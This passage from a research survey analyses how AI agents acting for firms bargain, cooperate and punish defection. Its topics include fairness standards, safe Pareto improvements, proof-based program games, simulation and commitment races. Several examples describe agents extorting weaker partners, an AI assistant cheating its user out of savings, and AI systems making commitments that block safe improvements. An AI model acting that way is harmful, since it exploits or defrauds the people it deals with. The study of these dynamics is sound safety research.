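The researchers trained some agents with LOLA. Others used a form of tit for tat that learns a cooperative policy for a chosen standard and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. They then compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when the agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

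The LOLA agents were given no explicit standard, yet they settled on different concerts in separate runs. In the changed Coin Game, some tit-for-tat agents also wrongly treated the other agent's impartial standard as defection and punished it. This is a serious weakness in methods that rely on punishment, because each agent can treat the other as the one that started the conflict.

Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* agent as a remedy, which accepts a set of standards instead of one. If its opponent seems to be following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only what it classes as real defection. In the repeated concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

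However, an agent that accepts more standards can end up with a worse deal for its principal. If Firm A's agent accepts all four standards and Firm B's accepts only the greatest total, the firms end up at *p* = 1. Each principal therefore has a reason to submit a short list of standards, and two short lists may not overlap. The experiments gave each agent full knowledge of the other's rewards, a hand-written set of standards and many rounds to adjust, none of which the firms can count on in a one-shot deal.

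Newer studies of language models provide little evidence about which deal agents cooperate on when payoffs are unequal. Tewolde and colleagues used a trust game with unequal roles, but the published percentages show how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, not how they divided it.

### Accepting some unfair offers

An agent that always refuses deals it considers unfair gets nothing from an honest partner with a different standard of fairness, but always accepting them encourages everyone to demand more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed that an agent accept such a deal only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from the deal the agent considers fair.

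Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that know each other's code. Always cooperating gives each program a payoff of 12, and always defecting gives each 8. A program that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and its opponent 13, because accepting would reward opponents for claiming a different standard of fairness. But it can accept a deal that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent gets 1 less than the fair payoff by insisting on its own standard, and both still do better than by always defecting.

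An agent can apply this principle to a take-it-or-leave-it offer by randomizing whether it accepts. Suppose Firm A considers equal gains fair, so Firm B's fair share is 0.875. If Firm B demands *p* = 1, which is worth 2 to it, Firm A's agent accepts with probability at most 0.875/2, or about 44%. The table shows the highest acceptance rates at which Firm B gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share, assuming that a refusal leads to mutual defection.

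| *p* that Firm B demands | Highest acceptance rate | Firm A's average | Firm B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 100% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.44 | 0.875 |
| 0.917 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 43.75% | 0.22 | 0.875 |

If Firm A's agent accepts unfair demands slightly less often than this, Firm B does best by demanding only what Firm A considers fair. If Firm B sincerely believes that the fair deal is the one with the greatest total and won't ask for less, both firms still get something. The result also depends on who makes the offer. If Firm A proposes equal gains and Firm B follows the same rule with its own standard of fairness, Firm B's agent accepts at most 57% of the time and each firm averages 0.5.

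The acceptance rate also needs a safety margin. Suppose Firm B must fix its demand before knowing which firm it will meet, and some firms in A's position accept any demand. If the others accept *p* = 1 with probability 43%, Firm B gains by demanding it once slightly more than 1% of firms accept any demand. If the others accept it 30% of the time, that share has to exceed about 20%. But the lower rate cuts Firm A's average against an honest Firm B from about 0.22 to 0.15.

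Stuart Armstrong suggested a more generous rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. Firm A would get 0.5 and Firm B 0.875, for example if A's agent cooperated about 52% of the time and B's about 68%. Neither firm could raise its own payoff by changing its standard of fairness, because that standard affects only what the other firm gets. Another commenter considered this a weakness, since a spiteful agent could lower the other's payoff without lowering its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that demands too much also lowers its own payoff.

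Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, and his principle covers only how an agent should use it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that puts the idea in mathematical form, likewise assumes that each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

Both that post and *Cooperative Oracles* also take the players' payoffs as given. In a real deal, Firm A would have to know what each offer is worth to Firm B and what Firm B could get elsewhere. Yudkowsky warns that refusing an unfair offer doesn't deter someone who can make the same offer to another party. Firm B must also be able to see the acceptance rule in advance and trust that A's agent will follow it, because once an offer of 0.5 has been made, A always gains more by accepting it than by refusing.

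### Improvements that don't require agreement on fairness

*Safe Pareto improvements* try to reduce the harm from a dispute about fairness without resolving the dispute. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

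The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, says in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in 2016 while working there. He and Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory in 2022. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the appeal with an example in which someone must decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe improvement avoids this question because it is better for both players in every case.

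Sauerberg and Oesterheld build such improvements with *token games*, in which the players choose between actions that have no effect in themselves, such as words on slips of paper. Before choosing, the players commit to what they will do for each combination of choices. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original, so that each player's payoffs are a rescaled version of the old ones, and no outcome may be worse for anyone than the corresponding outcome in the original. In one version of Chicken, two drivers who both go straight get −9 each. The token game halves every payoff and adds 2.5, which turns −9 into −2 and leaves a payoff of 5 unchanged. The players produce the new payoffs by using side payments and an action that nobody would normally choose.

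The delivery firms' dispute can be written as a similar game. Each agent either insists on its own standard or gives way. If both give way, they settle on *p* = 0.8. The table lists Firm A's payoff first.

| A's agent | B's agent | Original payoffs | Token game with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Insists | 0, 0 | 0, 1.33 |
| Insists | Gives way | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.875, 1.625 |
| Gives way | Insists | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 2 |
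| Gives way | Gives way | 0.7, 1.4 | 0.7, 1.8 |

Without payments between the firms, no token game helps. Three of the four outcomes are already Pareto-optimal, so a safe improvement can't change their payoffs. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the 0 that each firm gets when both insist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this obstacle remains even if players can commit to destroying some of their own gains.

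With payments, the token game in the last column becomes possible. For example, when only A's agent insists, both agents cooperate fully and Firm B pays Firm A 0.375. Each of Firm B's payoffs is now one third of its old value plus 1.33, so its incentives keep the same structure. But Firm A gains nothing in any outcome. The deal with payoffs of 0.5 and 2 already has the greatest total, so it has to stay as it is. Because Firm A's fixed payoff of 0.5 lies between its other payoffs, any rescaling that raised the lower ones would reduce the higher ones. The improvement is safe for Firm A, but Firm A has no reason to accept it and might hold out for a share.

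Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider a contract with an outside party that pays or collects money depending on the outcome. Such a contract makes safe improvements possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, their methods found improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and payments helped most. The experiments measured how often improvements exist and did not test how often agents would adopt them.

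The guarantee also assumes that players treat two games with the same structure alike, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This is plausible for ideal players but doubtful for language models whose choices change when the same similarity score is reworded. If B's agent insisted more often in the token game because conflict no longer left it with 0, Firm A could end up worse off.

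### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply safe improvements to programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal might expect the other to give way, and so submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot.

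A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage. It works out what both sides' original programs would do, and if the outcome is inefficient, it looks for a better one. To avoid having to name exactly the same improvement, each program can offer a set:

1. Each program lists the improvements that it would accept, and the list may depend on the other program.
2. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.
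3. If they don't, both programs do what they would have done originally.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, no principal has a reason to refuse a minimum guarantee. The guarantee gives each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. A player can add outcomes to its list that raise the other player's payoff to this minimum and no further. This doesn't weaken the first player's bargaining position, because the other player gains no new way to push for more.

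The guarantee doesn't help the delivery firms if it is applied directly, because the Pareto-optimal outcomes include those in which one firm exploits the other. Each firm's minimum is therefore −1, which is worse than mutual defection. If the firms first exclude deals that leave either of them below 0, the minimum rises only to 0. If they can agree to consider only values of *p* between 0.625 and 1, Firm A is guaranteed at least 0.5 and Firm B at least 0.875, which are their payoffs under Armstrong's rule. Renegotiation therefore helps the firms only after they have narrowed the dispute to a few reasonable standards.

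The proof assumes that each principal is certain the other won't punish its willingness to renegotiate. Firm B might instead bargain harder because it would now lose less if the negotiation failed. The programs also have to recognise each other's renegotiation procedure, which brings back some of the need for a common text, and they must know each other's payoffs. The shared rule for picking from the overlap is less of a problem, because each firm can adjust its list to suit whichever rule they use. Even when all the assumptions hold, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that principals can have beliefs that leave them with no more than the minimum.

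Agents may also commit too early. If both firms lock in their demands before either can read the other's program, they will have no chance to renegotiate. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule out safe improvements, or weaken the other side's reasons to accept such improvements. A companion guide, DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), explains how researchers could test language models for such behaviour.

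## Agents with unequal ability or information

Even when two firms value a deal equally, one firm's agent may reason better, learn faster, observe more or know more than the other's. To isolate these differences, suppose the records are equally valuable again. Each firm then gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

### A larger proof budget

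Suppose both firms submit versions of DUPOC, which cooperates only if it proves that the other program will. Firm A's version can search for proofs of up to a billion characters, and Firm B's only up to a million. The two programs can still cooperate, even though Firm B's can't repeat Firm A's larger search. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs cooperate whenever both search limits are above some threshold, however far apart the limits are.

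His argument concerns a single statement, that the programs cooperate at every pair of budgets above *k*. As with equal budgets, one general proof then covers every case. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. The programs can otherwise be written differently.
- Each program's search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the other program's code, because longer code takes more characters to reason about.
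- Both programs must search in the same proof system, which Barasz and colleagues' result for unlimited searches doesn't require.

If Firm B's proof-search budget is too small, its program finds no proof and defects. Firm A's program then can't prove that Firm B's program will cooperate, because it won't, so Firm A's program defects too. The weaker agent isn't exploited, but both firms lose the deal, and a larger budget for Firm A doesn't help. Firm A might do better to send Firm B the proof. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, and an invalid proof would fail the check. Firm B's program would still have to accept proofs of that length.

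### Exploiting an agent that cooperates by default

Agents with equal budgets can fare very differently if they have different defaults. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. When it plays DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD still cooperates. This happens because DUPOC defects only when its own proof search fails, and it is hard to prove that a search will fail.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program called AntiBot. It searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If there were a proof within its budget, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the proven statement false. So no such proof fits within the budget, and AntiBot defects without being able to prove that it will. In general, proving that a search has failed can take a larger budget than the search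 itself.

A large enough difference in budgets changes the outcome between DUPOC and CUPOD. If one program's budget is only ten characters, its search must fail, because the statement to be proved is longer than that. A program with a large budget can prove that this search fails and predict what the other program will do.

| Budgets | DUPOC | CUPOD | Payoff to DUPOC's firm | Payoff to CUPOD's firm |
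|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | defects | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| DUPOC's is large, CUPOD's is ten characters | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| DUPOC's is ten characters, CUPOD's is large | defects | defects | 0 | 0 |

Extra reasoning power therefore lowers the payoff of DUPOC's firm by 1 in this pairing, because DUPOC can now prove that CUPOD will cooperate, and so cooperates too. CUPOD's firm does best with a tiny proof-search budget, though such a CUPOD would also cooperate with DefectBot. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how long a proof that a search failed has to be, which is an open question.

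### A partner that can't push back

Unequal learning ability can do more lasting harm. Weis and colleagues trained an agent against a partner whose weights were frozen but which still adapted to the agent's play. The agent learned to extort the partner, which couldn't resist as a second extorter would have.

Suppose the delivery firms swap records every week and Firm A's agent uses the extortion rule described earlier, but repays cooperation with probability *r* instead of half the time. If *r* is above one third and Firm B cares about next week almost as much as this one, Firm B's best reply is to cooperate. Firm B then averages 3*r* − 1 a week and Firm A averages 3 − *r*.

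| *r* | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

If B's agent always gives its best reply, Firm A gains by lowering *r* until it is just above one third. B's agent is exploitable because it adapts correctly every time. The extortion can last as long as B's agent doesn't refuse low values of *r*. If it could also learn across games, it might learn to refuse them, which would give Firm A a reason to offer more.

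Freezing an agent isn't always harmful. Piche and colleagues' frozen agents, which had learned to reciprocate, taught new agents to cooperate. The effect depends on whether the frozen agent punishes a bad deal or accepts anything better than nothing.

There is little evidence on how large a gap in learning ability cooperation can survive. Weis and colleagues' main experiments pair a learner with another that uses the same method or with a partner that does not learn, but not with one that learns at, say, a tenth of the speed. Foerster and colleagues' results include one intermediate case, in which LOLA, a method that anticipates its partner's learning, played an ordinary learner. LOLA achieved about 72% of the gain from full cooperation and its partner about 46%, while two ordinary learners achieved almost none. An unequal pair can therefore do better than two equally limited agents, even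 if the stronger agent gains more.

### When only one agent can look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If she does, she hires the assistant only if it was honest in the simulation. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

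| | Bobble is honest | Bobble cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hires without looking** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium. With it, there is also an equilibrium in which both sides gain:

1. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 and hire without looking. Bobble would then have a reason to cheat.
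2. If Bobble cheats with probability *q*, a simulation saves Alice 100*q* on average, so she is willing either to simulate or to hire without looking when *q* is 7%.
3. If Alice hires without looking with probability *t*, cheating earns Bobble 150*t* on average. This equals the 25 it gets from honesty when *t* is one sixth, so Alice simulates the other five sixths of the time.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If the programmer charged only $1,000 per simulation, Alice would still simulate five sixths of the time, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. Cheaper simulation makes Bobble cheat less often but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If a simulation cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear.

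Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind is possible when simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. The second condition means that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player committed to its best action and the other player then responded. The theorem also assumes that ties between the simulator's best responses don't affect the simulated player's payoff.

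The delivery firms don't meet this condition. If A's agent sees that B's will cooperate, its best response is still to defect, so B's agent has no reason to cooperate. Firm A could promise that its agent will copy B's action, but if Firm B can't inspect the agent's program, Firm A could secretly replace that program with one that defects and get a payoff of 3. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can't see the other's action therefore needs evidence about the agent that can see its own. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits a 1971 book by Nigel Howard with the first study of games in which only one player can respond to the other's action.

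One-sided simulation can hurt both players. In another example, two partners each expect to gain 100 from a joint business, and one of them chooses a password to protect the profits. If the other could simulate that choice, it could learn the password and steal the money. The partner who chooses the password would foresee this and turn down the business, so both would prefer simulation to be impossible.

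These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate, even about the outcome of random choices, and that the simulated agent can't distinguish it from the real interaction. They also assume that Bobble deploys the code it shared. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the other party might supply fake code or change its code afterwards.

### Information that is dangerous to reveal

Sometimes an agent would benefit from revealing one fact but can't do so without revealing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong or weak.

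Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong Country 2 refuses and they fight, although both would have preferred a split that gave 0.7 to Country 2.

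Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength. In many situations, agents that can prove such facts will disclose them, because others treat silence as a bad sign. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in Country 2's defences, which Country 1 could exploit in a sneak attack. If the attack reduced Country 2's payoff by 0.3, the better split would leave it with only 0.4, so it would rather fight.

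DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure part of the commitment. Each player submits a *device* that decides both how to act and whether to reveal the player's private information, depending on the other players' devices:

1. If every device is the expected one, all of them reveal their information and carry out the agreed deal.
2. If one player submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to that player and hold its payoff down as far as they can.

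Country 2 admits inspectors only if Country 1's device commits Country 1 to the peaceful split and rules out a sneak attack. Withholding information from a player that deviates matters because the punishment may depend on that player not having it.

This leads to another folk theorem, in which the devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure under punishment. If players couldn't prove their private information, a deal would also have to remove any incentive to lie about it. That isn't necessary here because a device can reveal only the truth or nothing.

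The theorem assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have, submit binding devices simultaneously, and share a source of randomness, which could be a natural event that everyone observes. The devices recognise each other by identity, as CliqueBot does, so a harmless difference could prevent a deal. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version from programs that simulate each other, extending the method behind ε-grounded FairBot. These programs respond to what the others would do, and no player can gain more than a small amount by submitting a different program.

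Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that software agents could also copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the agents need for a bargain. This could help the delivery firms. Firm A can't check that Firm B's record is up to date without seeing it, but once A has seen it, A no longer needs to trade its own record for it. A copy of A's agent could examine the record on B's machines and report only "current" or "out of date". Firm A would have to trust B's machines, and Firm B would have to be sure that the copy couldn't send anything else.

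### The advantage of committing first

The program game assumes that each firm submits its program before seeing the other's. If Firm A can commit irreversibly to a program first, it can demand an unequal deal even though the game is symmetric. Suppose it submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time if Firm B's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Firm B sees this program before choosing its own. If it accepts the deal, it gets 0.2 and Firm A gets 2.6, the same split as in the extortion example. If it refuses, it gets at most 0. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* traces the idea that irreversible commitment can be an advantage in bargaining to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work.

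Greater transparency can make this worse, because a demand works only if the other side believes it. Kovařík and colleagues show that being simulated can have the same effect as moving first. In Chicken, a simulator that is rewarded for simulating the other driver will always do so, which lets the other driver commit to going straight and forces the simulator to swerve. This eliminates the equilibrium the simulator would have preferred.

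The effect on each method of cooperation differs:

- **Identical code:** the first firm to publish a text can write the 40% rule into it as easily as an equal split.
- **Proof and simulation:** Firm A's program can use either to check that B's program accepts its demand. DUPOC would refuse the demand, but a firm that already knows A's program earns more by submitting one that accepts.
- **Language models as judges:** accurate reading makes the demand more credible.
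- **Similarity:** Firm A has less room for an unequal demand if the score treats both firms alike, because Firm B can copy A's policy and both will then earn the same.
- **Learning:** committing first means that an agent stops learning first. A frozen extorter gains from this, while a frozen agent that accepts any profitable deal loses.
- **Contracts:** the firm that makes the only offer has the advantage.

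If both firms rush to submit the 40% program, both programs defect and both firms get 0, because each program requires the other to cooperate every time.

*Boomerang*, a forum post, proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision conditional on the others' decisions. The delivery firms could then discover that their demands were incompatible and withdraw them. But this would work only if both firms adopted the protocol in advance and neither could make a binding commitment outside it.

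A firm can also protect itself by committing early. If Firm B submits DUPOC first and Firm A can see it, Firm A does best by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and each firm gets 2. Even if both firms submit DUPOC without seeing the other's program, the programs cooperate as long as their proof-search budgets are large enough.
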